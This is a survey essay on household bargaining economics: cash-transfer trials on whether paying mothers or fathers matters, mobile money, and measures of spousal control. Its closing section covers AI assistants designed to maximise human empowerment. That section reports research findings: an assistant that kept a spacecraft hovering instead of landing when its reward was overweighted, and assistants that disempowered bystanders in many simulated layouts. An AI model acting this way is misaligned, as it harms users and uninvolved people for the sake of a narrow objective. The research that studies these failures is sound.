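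The British result counts against the divorce-threat version of the bargaining model, at least if the mother would have kept the children and received the support for them under either system. The Mexican test somewhat favours the collective model, since a household could fail it. But none of the main studies randomly gave the same grant to some mothers and some fathers, and when later experiments did, they often found no difference.

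## 2013 to 2026: experiments that randomise who is paid

Researchers can separate the effect of having more money from the effect of who receives it by randomly assigning couples to three groups. In one group the wife receives a grant, in another the husband receives the same amount, and in the third neither receives anything. Jayachandran and Voena add that both spouses must be eligible before the draw. A trial that gave grants to women and men who ran shops, for example, would compare two kinds of household, because families in which the wife runs a shop may differ in many other ways from those in which the husband does.

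In the example of Ana and Ben, whose weights follow their shares of the income, a grant of 10 raises spending on the child from 40 to 46 if Ana receives it and to 42 if Ben does. The average is 44, so the effect of being richer is 4. The effect of who receives the grant is the difference between 46 and 42, which is also 4. The PROGRESA evaluation had no group in which fathers were paid, so it could measure only the combined effect, which in this example is the increase of 6.

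A difference in spending on goats is as much evidence against income pooling as a difference in spending on school books. Most researchers look more narrowly for a shift towards things they expect women to value more than men do. A trial can therefore provide evidence against income pooling even if it doesn't show that mothers favour children.

### Large grants in Kenya

*The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor* (Haushofer and Shapiro, 2016) reports an experiment run with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households cash without conditions. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, lists the sample as 1,440 households in 120 villages in Rarieda, Kenya. Of these households, 503 received money. The researchers drew lots to decide whether the husband or the wife received it, whether it came all at once or monthly, and whether it was worth $404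 or $1,525 after adjusting for Kenyan prices.

The grants increased households' assets, spending and food security, whichever spouse received them. Couples' average stress fell more when the wife received the money, but their happiness did not improve more. The researchers did not measure who made the household's decisions.

Wang, Qiu and Luo (2019), in *Impact of unconditional cash transfers*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the main results almost exactly. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the sample was still small. Household spending differed by an estimated $2 between the wives' group and the husbands' group, with a standard error (a measure of how much such estimates vary from sample to sample) of $10.28. Almås, Somville and Vandewalle (2020), in *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers*, point out that this estimate is compatible with a true difference of $15 in either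 direction.

### Money for school in Morocco and Burkina Faso

Najy Benhassine and co-authors (2015) randomised who received the money in a large trial of small payments to families in poor rural areas of Morocco. Some families received the payments only if their children attended school. Others received them unconditionally, labelled as support for education. School participation rose a great deal, and neither the condition nor the choice of recipient made much difference.

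It is unclear how many of the Moroccan mothers controlled the money. Jayachandran and Voena report that only a third of female recipients collected it alone, compared with 70% of male recipients. The other women usually came with their husband or another relative. The label is another complication, because a father who receives money "for education" may spend it on school even if he would have spent an ordinary windfall on something else.

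Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga (2016), in *Evidence from a Randomized Evaluation of the Household Welfare Impacts*, varied both the recipient and the conditions of payments in 75 villages in Burkina Faso. Mothers received conditional payments in 15 villages and unconditional payments in another 15. Fathers received payments in 30 other villages, split the same way, and the remaining 15 villages received nothing. Each of the four arrangements covered about 540 poor households, which could expect around $67 a year for two years, or 7% of their spending.

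Payments to mothers raised school enrolment by 13.8 percentage points, from 38.3% in the comparison villages. Payments to fathers raised it slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other outcomes did depend on the recipient. By the end of the trial, families had more livestock and grew more peanuts, the main cash crop, if the father had received the money. After the first year, when the rains had been poor, young children were taller and heavier for their age if their father, rather than their mother, had been paid. The researchers suggest this is because fathers in the region are responsible for providing the family's food. But a blood test for inflammation showed an improvement only when mothers received the money, and children worked longer hours when fathers received it.

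These differences would contradict income pooling if they are real, but Akresh and colleagues compared many outcomes in two rounds of surveys, so some differences would have appeared by chance. The livestock result and the advantage in children's growth each appeared in only one round, and Jayachandran and Voena consider the growth result weak evidence. The peanut result is more convincing because it appeared in both rounds. In a World Bank blog post, Akresh and colleagues concluded that policymakers should question the assumption that it is always better to pay the mother.

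### Food spending in North Macedonia

The clearest effect of who is paid comes from North Macedonia, where Alex Armand and co-authors (2020) studied payments to families with a child in secondary school. When mothers received the money, households spent more on food, and families with low total spending had more nutritious diets. They also spent somewhat less on alcohol and tobacco, although this result was only marginally significant. An earlier evaluation of the programme found no significant difference in school enrolment. This is less surprising because the payments depended on attendance, which gave both parents the same reason to keep a child in school.

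A separate experiment suggests that these payments also gave mothers more control. Researchers asked women how much money they would give up to receive a small sum themselves rather than have it go to their husbands. Women whom the programme paid were willing to give up less than women whose husbands it paid. The researchers interpret this to mean that a woman who already has a say over money will give up less to gain more control. However, many women would accept the money themselves only if they got more than their husbands would have. For them, a low willingness to pay may have reflected fear of conflict or a belief that women should not handle money.

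### Weekly payments in India

Almås and colleagues tested the effect of who receives money when it comes without conditions or labels. In 17 villages in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, they randomly chose either a man or a woman in each of 531 households to receive 150 rupees, about $2, after each weekly interview for up to 24 weeks. They described the weekly payment as about half of a household's average food spending, although their baseline figure of 367 rupees a week implies closer to 40%.

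At each interview, recipients reported what their household had earned, saved and bought, using a list of 195 items. Total spending, saving, income and the nutritional value of the food did not differ significantly between households with a male recipient and those with a female recipient. For food spending, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% lower to 12% higher when a woman received the money, so a large effect is unlikely.

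The researchers call their trial highly powered, meaning it was likely to detect even small effects. This is a fair description of the food result but less so of the total spending result, where the interval runs from about 225 rupees a week lower to 280 higher, although the payment was only 150 rupees.

Two results suggest that the recipient did matter. In a given week, 31% of households with a male recipient bought hair oil, lotion or perfume, and the share was about 10 percentage points higher when the recipient was a woman. Female recipients also reported that wives had more say in household decisions. Almås and colleagues conclude that the payments empowered women and that the unitary model does not fit. The collective model could explain the pattern if spouses agree on how much to spend on food or clothes but not on whose clothes to buy.

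The evidence on decisions is weaker than it looks. The recipients were the people who answered the questions, and women described wives as more influential than men did even before the first payment. On the researchers' index, the gap between women's and men's answers was 1.59 at the start and 1.65 at the end. They report an effect of 0.88 after adjusting for each person's first answer. But because people's answers vary over time, the first answer predicts the last one imperfectly, so the adjustment removed only about half of the original gap.

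The raw answers also show little sign of an effect. If a wife scores 100 for a decision she makes alone and 50 for a joint one, wives' average score rose from about 30 to 34 according to men who received the payments, and from 45 to 48 according to women who received them. Wives therefore gained at least as much when the man received the money. The purchases of hair oil may have a similar explanation, since a woman is more likely than her husband to remember buying it.

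The sample also included unmarried people, such as widows, who had no husband to share decisions with. Among the recipients, 82% of the women were married, compared with 93% of the men.

### A comparison across programmes

Combining many trials can compensate for small samples, but few trials randomise the recipient. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), Crosta, Karlan and colleagues analysed 114 papers on 73 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Only six of these programmes randomly chose whether to pay a man or a woman. Another 11 targeted men, too few for a reliable comparison, so the researchers compared programmes that targeted women with those that targeted neither sex.

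For every $100 that households received, monthly consumption rose by $3.10 (95% credible interval $2.40 to $3.90) in programmes aimed at women and by $1.70 ($1.10 to $2.20) in untargeted ones. Household income also rose more in programmes aimed at women, but there was no clear difference in children's height, weight or schooling.

This comparison does not test income pooling, because the choice to target women was not randomised. The statistical model also did not control for any other feature of the programmes. Crosta and colleagues found that consumption rose more when a programme's name or advice presented the money as meant for children or food. If programmes that targeted women used such messages more often, the messages would account for some of the apparent effect of paying women.

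The comparison could also understate the effect, because the researchers counted a programme as untargeted if households could choose the recipient, even if most of them chose a woman.

### How large a difference has to be

By convention, researchers want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. The smallest difference that meets this standard is about 2.8 times the standard error. The multiplier is the sum of 1.96 (the threshold for significance at the 5% level) and 0.84 (the margin needed for an 80% chance of passing it). The standard error for household spending in Kenya was $10.28, so the trial could reliably detect a difference between the effects of wives' and husbands' grants only if it was at least about $29 in either direction.

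Jayachandran and Voena apply the same reasoning to children's health and education in Kenya. They report that the comparison between recipients, with a sample of 762 households, could detect only gaps of at least 0.25 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much households differ from one another. Since 503 households received grants, the 762 presumably include some that did not.)

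They illustrate the size of this gap with a yes-or-no purchase for a child, such as a medical check-up. Suppose 20% of families buy it without a grant, and grants to men raise this to 32%. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of families that buy. At 32%, this is about 0.47, and a quarter of it is about 12 percentage points. Grants to women would therefore have to raise the rate to at least 44%, an increase of 24 points, or twice the effect of grants to men.

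If grants to women instead raised the rate to 38%, their effect would be 1.5 times that of grants to men. Most people would consider that difference important, but a trial of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

Halving the smallest gap an experiment can detect takes four times as many households, because that gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The table shows the approximate smallest detectable gap when half the grants go to women and half to men.

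| Households receiving a grant | Smallest detectable gap, in standard deviations | Purchase rate needed with grants to women, if grants to men give 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 38% |
| 8,000 | 0.06 | 35% |

These figures assume that researchers draw lots separately for each household. In Burkina Faso they drew lots for whole villages. Neighbours share the same weather, school and clinic, so each additional household in a village adds less information. With 36 households per village and a modest correlation of 0.05 between neighbours, the 2,160 households that received payments would be about as informative as 785 independent ones.

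Small payments make the problem worse. Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 50 and one of them receives a grant of 7, a share of spending similar to that of the Burkina Faso payments. If Ana's weight follows her share of the income, they spend 44.2 on the child when she receives the grant and 41.4 when Ben does. If spending on children varies between families with a standard deviation of 20, this difference of 2.8 is 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,600 independent households to detect it, even though income fully determines the parents' weights in this example.

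### Explanations for finding no difference

Jayachandran and Voena conclude that the randomised trials have given mixed results and often lacked statistical power, but have generally failed to reject income pooling. On children's outcomes, the trials almost uniformly fail to reject equal effects from paying women and paying men. In Bolivia, for example, where families received cooked rice and rice seeds instead of cash, the recipient's sex made no difference to children's growth.

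Low statistical power is a good explanation for the Kenyan results, but not for the result on food spending in India, where the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large difference.

Another possibility is that husbands and wives want the same things for their children. The Nairobi experiment on children's meals partly supports this, since participating fathers spent, if anything, a larger share of the budget on the meals than mothers did. But parents can agree on how much to spend on their children and disagree about how to divide it among them. Jayachandran and Voena describe a study in which fathers, but not mothers, spent more on sons than on daughters. Where fathers favour sons, paying mothers could benefit girls at the expense of boys and leave average spending on children unchanged.

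Alternatively, the payments may not have changed who controlled the money. Two signs of this are the Moroccan women who did not collect their payments alone and the Indian answers about decisions, when read without the adjustment. In North Macedonia, by contrast, there was evidence that mothers gained control, and food spending rose. This pattern fits the idea that the recipient matters only when the payment changes who decides. But the pattern comes from a handful of trials that differed in many other ways, and the researchers in Morocco, Kenya and Burkina Faso did not measure mothers' say over spending.

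A husband can also offset his wife's grant by giving her less of his own money. A payment that lasts six months or two years may do little to improve a wife's alternatives to her marriage. The British child benefit reform moved money permanently, so couples had more reason to renegotiate. Jayachandran and Voena add that people may gain more influence from money they have earned than from a grant that a policymaker assigned to them.

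The earlier studies may also have exaggerated the effect of paying women. Researchers could test many outcomes and emphasise the significant ones, and journals may have been more willing to publish significant results. Many recent experimenters, including Haushofer and Shapiro, announced in advance which outcomes would be their main ones, which makes it harder to leave out a null result.

Selection of this kind can inflate estimates even when the effect is real. In a trial that can reliably detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, an estimate has to exceed about 0.175 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 75% too large. A reader who saw only significant results would expect the next trial to find a much bigger effect than it is likely to find.

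It is harder to believe that selective publication produced the whole pattern. Jayachandran and Voena note that none of the early studies found that children benefited more from their father's income than from their mother's. If both parents' incomes had the same effect, chance should have produced some significant results in favour of fathers. Researchers or journals would have had to suppress those results in particular. That is possible, since economists widely expected mothers' income to benefit children more, but nobody has shown that it happened.

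### What remains of the case against the unitary model

The new trials do not show that couples pool their income. Most are too imprecise to distinguish pooling from a moderate effect of who receives the money. The Indian food result comes closest to positive evidence for pooling, but Almås and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits spouses who both pay towards the same thing without cooperating.

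Economists still have good reason to reject the unitary model's claim that households in general behave like one person. Part of the evidence against it, from Browning and Chiappori's work on Canadian couples, is how couples respond to prices, which trials that randomise the recipient do not test. The British findings on toys and tobacco also remain valid, since no trial has reproduced a permanent, nationwide transfer between spouses. The rise in food spending in North Macedonia is experimental evidence against the model.

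The trials count more against the policy conclusion many people drew from the older studies, which was that a government can reliably direct money to children by paying their mothers. This may be true in some places, and Jayachandran and Voena think it unlikely that fathers' income is systematically better for children. But the effect of paying mothers instead of fathers is not large or general enough to appear consistently when researchers randomise the recipient.

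Alderman and colleagues had argued that governments should assume the collective model partly because paying the mother by mistake would do little harm. The results from Burkina Faso weaken that argument. If children there really grew better in a dry year when their fathers received the money, they would have grown less well under a rule of always paying mothers. Jayachandran and Voena want future trials to measure how much say each spouse has in spending the grant, as well as what the family buys, to find out why the recipient matters in some places and not in others.

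## 2007 to 2026: when receiving money gives control over it

A grant may not give a wife more say if it barely improves her alternatives or if her husband controls the money. Models of limited commitment show how much her alternatives would have to improve before she gained more say. Experiments that vary how women receive money, and who else knows about it, help show when the women keep control of it.

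### When a better alternative changes nothing

*Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (Mazzocco, 2007) introduced limited commitment into family economics. Under limited commitment, spouses renegotiate only when one of them would otherwise abandon their agreement. The alternative to the agreement can be divorce or a marriage in which they no longer cooperate.

Suppose Ana's weight is 0.3, so she and Ben divide their budget of 100 into 12 for Ana, 56 for Ben and 32 for their child. If they separated, the child would live with Ana, and the cost of a second home would leave Ana with 30 to spend and Ben with 50. Ana would then spend 12 on herself, the same as in the marriage, but only 18 on the child, so she is better off married.

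The government now introduces a benefit of 10 for separated parents who live with their child. If Ana left, she could spend 16 on herself and 24 on the child. Her utility would still be lower than with 12 and 32, so Ben has no need to offer her more, and the benefit has no effect on how they live.

A benefit of 20, however, would make Ana prefer separation, with 20 for herself and 30 for the child, to what she has now. To keep her, Ben has to accept a rise in her weight to about 0.39, which gives Ana 15.5, the child 35.5 and Ben 49. He agrees because separation would give him only 1 more for himself and leave the child with 5.5 less. Her weight then stays at 0.39 even if the government later abolishes the benefit. In a bargaining model based on the threat of divorce, both benefits would have improved Ana's threat point and changed the division.

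An improvement can also have no effect because the spouse who gains from it already has a very good position, or because divorce carries a heavy stigma. Jayachandran and Voena add that a reform may help existing wives more than new ones, because people who marry later may allow for it in advance.

### Testing what spouses can promise

Mazzocco used American household spending data to test whether spouses' weights stay fixed after the wedding, as full commitment implies, and strongly rejected that hypothesis. He called the alternative "no commitment", a term economists now use for couples who renegotiate everything each period. In an earlier draft, *Household Intertemporal Behavior*, he also found that the standard model of how a household spreads its spending over time fitted people living alone but not couples.

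Past wages can help distinguish limited commitment from no commitment. Suppose Ana's hourly pay rose unexpectedly last year. With no commitment, the couple renegotiate every year, so only this year's circumstances affect their weights. With limited commitment, last year's rise may have increased Ana's weight permanently. She would then take more free time this year, and Ben would work more, than you would expect from their current wages and wealth alone.

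In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labour Supply*, Theloudis and colleagues (2025) used this idea to reject both full commitment and no commitment in the United States. In *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) extended it to 15 European countries and rejected both models in 11, though in some only at the 10% level. They also tested whether wage changes moved hours in the direction that limited commitment predicts, and only the Greek data came close to contradicting that model.

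These are good reasons to think that couples sometimes renegotiate, but the effects are modest. In most of the countries, a 10% change in last year's wage changed a person's hours by at most 1% through its effect on the weights. The data for Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom were too weak to reject any of the three models.

### Money that reaches her own account

A wage rise does less for Ana's position if the money goes into Ben's account. In *On Her Own Account*, Field, Pande and colleagues (2021) studied women in India who could earn wages on public works. They randomly varied whether a woman received a bank account, training in how to use it, and direct deposit of those wages into her own account instead of her husband's. Women who received all three worked more than women who received only an account, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the deposits from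 that of the training.

The women also worked more in private jobs, even though the deposits applied only to public wages. Field and colleagues think social norms had been keeping women out of work. Three years later, women who had received the deposits and training were more accepting of women's employment, and their husbands saw less stigma in having a working wife. These changes appeared mainly in households where women had worked less and norms had been stricter. Women in those households also gained power and were still working more.

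Jayachandran and Voena describe a similar result from Côte d'Ivoire, where women in factories worked more when they could put part of their pay into a private savings account that restricted withdrawals. They also report a re-examination of trials in Ghana, India and Sri Lanka that gave women capital for their own small businesses. Some of the money apparently went into their husbands' businesses, which made investing in women look less profitable than it was.

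Sending money to a person's phone may make it harder for relatives to claim. In *Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money*, Riley (2024) compared 3,000 women in Uganda who received business loans either in cash or in a mobile-money account on their phones. After eight months, the women with digital loans had 11% more business capital and 15% higher profits than those who received cash. The gains were largest for women who had felt pressure to share money at home.

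This result needs some caution because Fiala, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money"*, found evidence that most participants were not assigned by the randomisation procedure described in the original paper. If so, randomisation is no longer a reason to assume that the groups were similar at the start, though they may have been. In a separate study in Tanzania, *Digital Financial Services and Women's Empowerment*, Heath and Riley (2024) randomly switched some of 152 women's lending groups to repaying their loans by mobile money, and the women in those groups gained more control over their finances.

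Accounts do not help everywhere. In Chhattisgarh, the Indian state where researchers had tested weekly payments to women and men, neither helping people open accounts nor paying them directly into those accounts changed what households bought. Jayachandran and Voena report that the researchers suspect strong norms against women handling money were the reason. An account in Ana's name gives her little control if she and Ben both expect him to decide how to use the money.

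### Control and violence in Uganda

Mobile money differs from cash in other ways besides secrecy. Greco, Gulesci and colleagues (2025), in *(Digital) cash transfers, privacy and women's empowerment*, designed a trial to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the form of payment. They recruited 2,000 married women in 250 Ugandan communities, all of whom already had a mobile-money account. Women in 200 of the communities received a single payment of about $50, in cash or by mobile money, and the researchers told half of these women's husbands about it. Women in the other 50 communities received nothing.

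About eight months later, women the researchers had paid by phone earned 31% more from their own separate work than women in the comparison group. They also had more say in household decisions (by 0.17 standard deviations), mainly about their children's schooling and health. Cash payments had neither effect, but they led more women to work jointly with their husbands, and the couples' joint earnings rose by 36%.

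Telling the husband about the payments made almost no difference to how much say his wife gained. Secrecy therefore does not seem to explain why mobile money gave women more control, although some of the secret payments may not have stayed secret. At the start of the trial, about half of the women in the comparison group said their partner knew the PIN for their account. In *Digital cash transfers, privacy and women's economic empowerment*, an article from BIGD, the research institute that took part in the trial, one woman explained that cash can be more private than mobile money when a partner knows the PIN.

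Women did earn more from work with their husbands if they had received mobile money secretly than if their husbands knew about it. Greco and colleagues suggest that some women knew how to invest in the couple's business but could not get their way once their husbands knew about the money.

At the start, 43% of the comparison group said their partner had been emotionally, physically or sexually violent towards them in the past year. Cash payments that the husband knew about reduced the share of women reporting such violence by 12.3 percentage points. The other three arrangements had no significant effect on violence, but husbands who knew about a mobile money payment became more controlling, for instance by trying to limit their wives' contact with friends and family.

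Greco and colleagues see a trade-off between giving women more control and reducing violence. They argue that cash led couples to work together, which eased their money worries without threatening the husband's position. This can be only part of the explanation, because joint earnings did not differ significantly between the two cash groups, yet violence fell only in the one where husbands knew about the money. Perhaps some husbands took the openness as a sign of trust, but the trial did not test this.

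The trade-off may also depend on the programme. A research round-up by VoxDev describes a Kenyan trial in which combining cash with a workshop on aspirations increased women's control over resources and reduced partner violence. The Ugandan study excluded women who lacked a phone or a mobile-money account in their own name, so its results may not apply to women with less independence.

If secrecy isn't the reason, mobile money may help because it marks the money as belonging to the woman. BIGD's *Beyond Privacy* reports an experiment with 235 married women in Tanzania that compared payment by phone, in loose cash and in an envelope labelled as the woman's, which tested whether a label could have an effect without any technology. Whether husbands could observe the women's choices made little difference, and the researchers concluded that mobile money helps mainly through this labelling. If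 they are right, Ana could gain more from an account that Ben knows about and regards as hers than from a secret one.

### Hidden money and hidden choices

Some spouses will accept less money in order to control it themselves. In another Ugandan experiment, researchers visited the husband and wife in each of 731 couples separately and offered each of them two investments to choose from. One paid 4,000 shillings in cash immediately to the spouse who chose it. The other paid 6,000 shillings to the other spouse the next day. If a couple shared all their money and wanted the same things, both spouses would choose the larger sum.

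Both spouses kept the smaller sum in 38% of the couples for whom the researchers had both answers. Both chose the larger sum in 18%, and the spouses chose differently in 44%. (The published discussion reverses the first two figures, which is inconsistent with its own table. Both spouses would then have chosen the larger sum in 123 of the couples whose wife answered first, but only 90 of those wives chose it.) Husbands were more willing than wives to send the money to their spouse (42% versus 24%).

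Participants may have kept the money because they wanted control over it, but impatience or mistrust of the researchers could also have contributed. The smaller payment came at once, while the larger one depended on the researchers keeping their word the next day. Mistrust is less likely than impatience, since the researchers had already visited the participants four times.

Men hide money too. In an experiment in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf (2009) found that husbands put money into their own accounts when their wives could not see the choice, and committed it to things they wanted for themselves when their wives could. When the couple discussed the decision first, husbands put the money into their wives' accounts. But discussion does not always help the wife. In a study in India that Jayachandran and Voena mention, women were less likely to take up a job offer if the researchers had given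 the couple a chance to discuss it.

Secrecy can make someone less happy even when it gives them the outcome they want. In Zambia, Ashraf, Erica Field and Jean Lee (2014) gave vouchers for contraception to some women alone and to others together with their husbands. Men in low- and middle-income countries tend to want larger families than women do. Women who received the voucher alone were more likely to seek contraception, including methods they could hide from their husbands, and less likely to give birth. But they later reported being less happy than women whose husbands had been involved.

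Jayachandran and Voena count this among the more convincing tests of what women do with power, because it let some wives decide alone without changing the family's income. The fall in happiness shows that the women with more control over whether to have a child were not better off in every respect, but its cause is less clear. Keeping a secret from a husband may be stressful, and a husband who discovers it may react badly.

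### Making a decision and influencing it

To find out whether a payment increased someone's power in the household, researchers need to measure that power. In low- and middle-income countries, many use questions from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large international series. These ask a woman whether she, her husband or the two of them together usually make decisions about her own health care, large household purchases and visits to her relatives.

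Husbands and wives often give different answers to these questions. A "large purchase" might be a cow to one person and a saucepan to another. Researchers also disagree about whether a woman who decides alone has more power than one who decides jointly with her husband.

Jayachandran and Voena's more basic objection is that making a decision is different from influencing it. Suppose Ben chooses what the family eats every night, but he knows what Ana likes and she is glad not to have to think about it. A survey that asks who decides would record that Ana has no say over dinner. If she did all the shopping but bought only what Ben approved of, the survey would record her as the one in charge.

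Some alternative questions measure influence more closely. One is whether a woman could make her own decisions if she wanted to, which would count Ana as having influence over a choice she has left to Ben. In a study in the Philippines, answers to this question matched a broader measure of personal autonomy better than answers to the standard questions did. Another is whether the household hears a woman's opinion before it buys something expensive. Researchers in north India compared 64 survey questions with long, open-ended interviews of 200 women, and answers to this question best matched the interviewers' assessments.

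Fredrik Carlsson and co-authors (2012) measured influence more directly in the Chinese experiment that compared spouses' separate and joint choices. Suppose that, when asked alone, Ana values €100 in a year's time at €90 today and Ben values it at €80. If they jointly settle on €84, Ana's weight in the decision is 0.4, because 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 84. If both had said €85 when alone, we couldn't tell from a joint answer of €85 who had more influence.

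This method does not show why one spouse gave way. Ana may have thought Ben was better with money, or wanted to please him, or been afraid to disagree.

### Delegation and fear of backlash

The same ambiguity affects the measure that Ingvild Almås and co-authors (2018) used in North Macedonia, which treats a woman as more powerful if she would give up little to receive a payment herself rather than have it go to her husband. A woman who shares decisions equally with her husband might give up only €2 of a €50 payment. The measure would rank her as less powerful than a woman who has no say and who, fearing her husband's anger, might refuse the money unless she received €10 more than he would have.

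The problem found in North Macedonia also appeared in later versions of the experiment in India and Myanmar, where many women would take the money themselves only if they were paid extra.

Partner violence is an unreliable measure of a woman's power for a related reason. She may suffer violence because she has little power, or because she has gained some and her husband is trying to take it back. A fall in violence could therefore mean that her position has improved or that she has stopped challenging him.

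People can also value making a choice for its own sake. In an experiment with couples in Pakistan, participants were more willing to pay to decide if they expected their spouse to choose something they didn't want, but some wanted to decide even when their decision could not affect the result. If Ana feels the same way, she loses something when Ben takes over decisions, even if he always chooses what she would have.

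Researchers in Nigeria asked couples how much they would pay to choose which goods their household received, rather than let their spouse choose. According to Jayachandran and Voena, two-thirds of the women left the decision to their husbands, while only a quarter of the men left it to their wives. Women who had received cash transfers were keener to decide but did not have more power. CDDRL's *Cash transfers and agency*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, adds that the transfers increased women's desire to decide only when their husbands could not see it. So at least some of the women who openly deferred to their husbands probably did not prefer to let them decide.

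## 2005 to 2026: AI assistants designed to increase a person's control

Economists have to infer a spouse's power from surveys, purchases and experiments. AI researchers can often calculate how much control someone has, because they work with simulated worlds whose rules they know completely. Their standard measure is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* to explain what a bacterium gains from sugar, a chimpanzee from status and a person from money in the bank, rather than to guide assistants. They argued that all three gain more options.

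### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a signal sent, and the later state of the world, as the agent perceives it, as the signal received. The mutual information between the two is the average amount that the later state reveals about the actions, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

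Suppose Paul can press one of four buttons, for 18, 19, 20 or 21°C, and he picks one at random while Ines is out. If the heating changes to the temperature he picked, Ines can work out which button he pressed from the temperature when she comes home. She would otherwise have needed two yes-or-no questions to find out, so the mutual information between his choice and the temperature is 2 bits. If the heating stays at 18°C whatever he presses, she can learn nothing about his choice from the temperature, and the mutual information is zero.

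With A for the action and S for the later state, the formula is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S), the entropy of S, measures how uncertain the later state is before anyone knows the action. H(S | A) measures how much uncertainty remains once they know it. Empowerment is the highest mutual information the agent could achieve by choosing actions with different probabilities:

empowerment = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) of the action

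In a later introduction, also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) work out what this means in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N, where N is the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Four temperatures give Paul 2 bits, and eight would give him 3. If two of his four buttons produced 19°C, he would have three outcomes and about 1.58 bits.

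Unreliable controls give a person less empowerment. If Paul can only turn the heating on or off, and the control works reliably, he has 1 bit of empowerment. If the system does the opposite of what he asks one time in ten, he has about 0.53 bits.

The measure also works for sequences of actions. Suppose a person on a large, empty grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. The 25 possible sequences of two moves lead to only 13 different squares, which gives 3.7 bits. In a corner, the person can reach six squares (2.6 bits). If a box blocks one of the corner's two exits, the person can reach four squares (2 bits). If boxes block both, the person can reach only the corner square itself (0 bits). Removing one box can therefore raise a trapped person's empowerment from 0 to 2 bits.

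Empowerment includes options the agent never uses, such as opening a locked room it has the key to, but the original definition counts only effects the agent can perceive. If the gas bill goes to Ines's account and Paul never sees it, his influence over the bill adds nothing to his empowerment.

### What people could do and what they usually do

The maximum is hard to calculate in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information calculated for the actions a person actually tends to take.

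The difference can be large. If Paul uses the 18°C and 21°C buttons equally often and never touches the others, his effective empowerment is 1 bit instead of 2. If he always presses 21°C, it is zero, because anyone who knows his habits could name the button he pressed without looking at the thermometer. Yet the controls work, and he gets the temperature he wants.

Effective empowerment is therefore as ambiguous as survey answers about who decides. It can be low because someone is powerless or because they have settled habits. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would also have little reason to keep the 20°C button working for the one evening a year when Paul wanted it.

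### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that infers what someone wants can guess wrong and help with the wrong thing. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that assistants instead increase the person's control, or empowerment. In their illustration, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly guesses B opens only B. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A and D closed because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

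They tested this in a simulation in which four boxes surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. When the robot guessed between two possible goals and one was right, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the robot's list, the person reached it in only 55% of trials, because the robot sometimes put a box on top of it. When the robot instead increased the person's empowerment, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

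In a second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with an assistant sharing the controls. Their success rate rose from 17% to 33% when the researchers rewarded the assistant for a rough approximation of empowerment. When the researchers gave this reward too much weight, however, the assistant kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, because landing would end the craft's ability to reach other positions.

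Myers and colleagues made empowerment easier to estimate in complex environments and tested their assistant with a simulated partner in a cooking game. In their family version of the hovering problem, a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop people from having children.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. The model was trained to complete text that a language model could easily predict and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In an 18-person trial, participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time. A similar home assistant might pay the electricity bill without asking but leave the choice of holiday open, though it would still need to know who in the family should decide.

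Each of these assistants had one person to help. Myers and colleagues noted that their method could equally be seen as maximising the empowerment of everyone other than the assistant, taken together. In a family, that would mean treating all the members as one agent, much as the unitary model does. Myers and colleagues added that designers must choose carefully whose empowerment to maximise.

### A user, a bystander and an assistant

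Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps only one of the people around it. Their experiments use a grid of 5 by 5 squares with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each head for a goal square, score a point on reaching it and then receive a new goal. Neither can move or walk through the boxes, but the assistant can move them. The program that generated the layouts put boxes next to the user's first square, so the user needed help from the start.

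The researchers trained each assistant with one of two objectives. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant's reward was an estimate of the user's effective empowerment. Under goal inference, the assistant acted on what it took the user's goal to be. Neither objective included the bystander's empowerment.

After training the assistant, the researchers added up the bystander's empowerment over a 50-step episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. They compared this total with the total when the assistant acted at random, and counted it as disempowerment if the total was lower with the trained assistant.

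They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box without being on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

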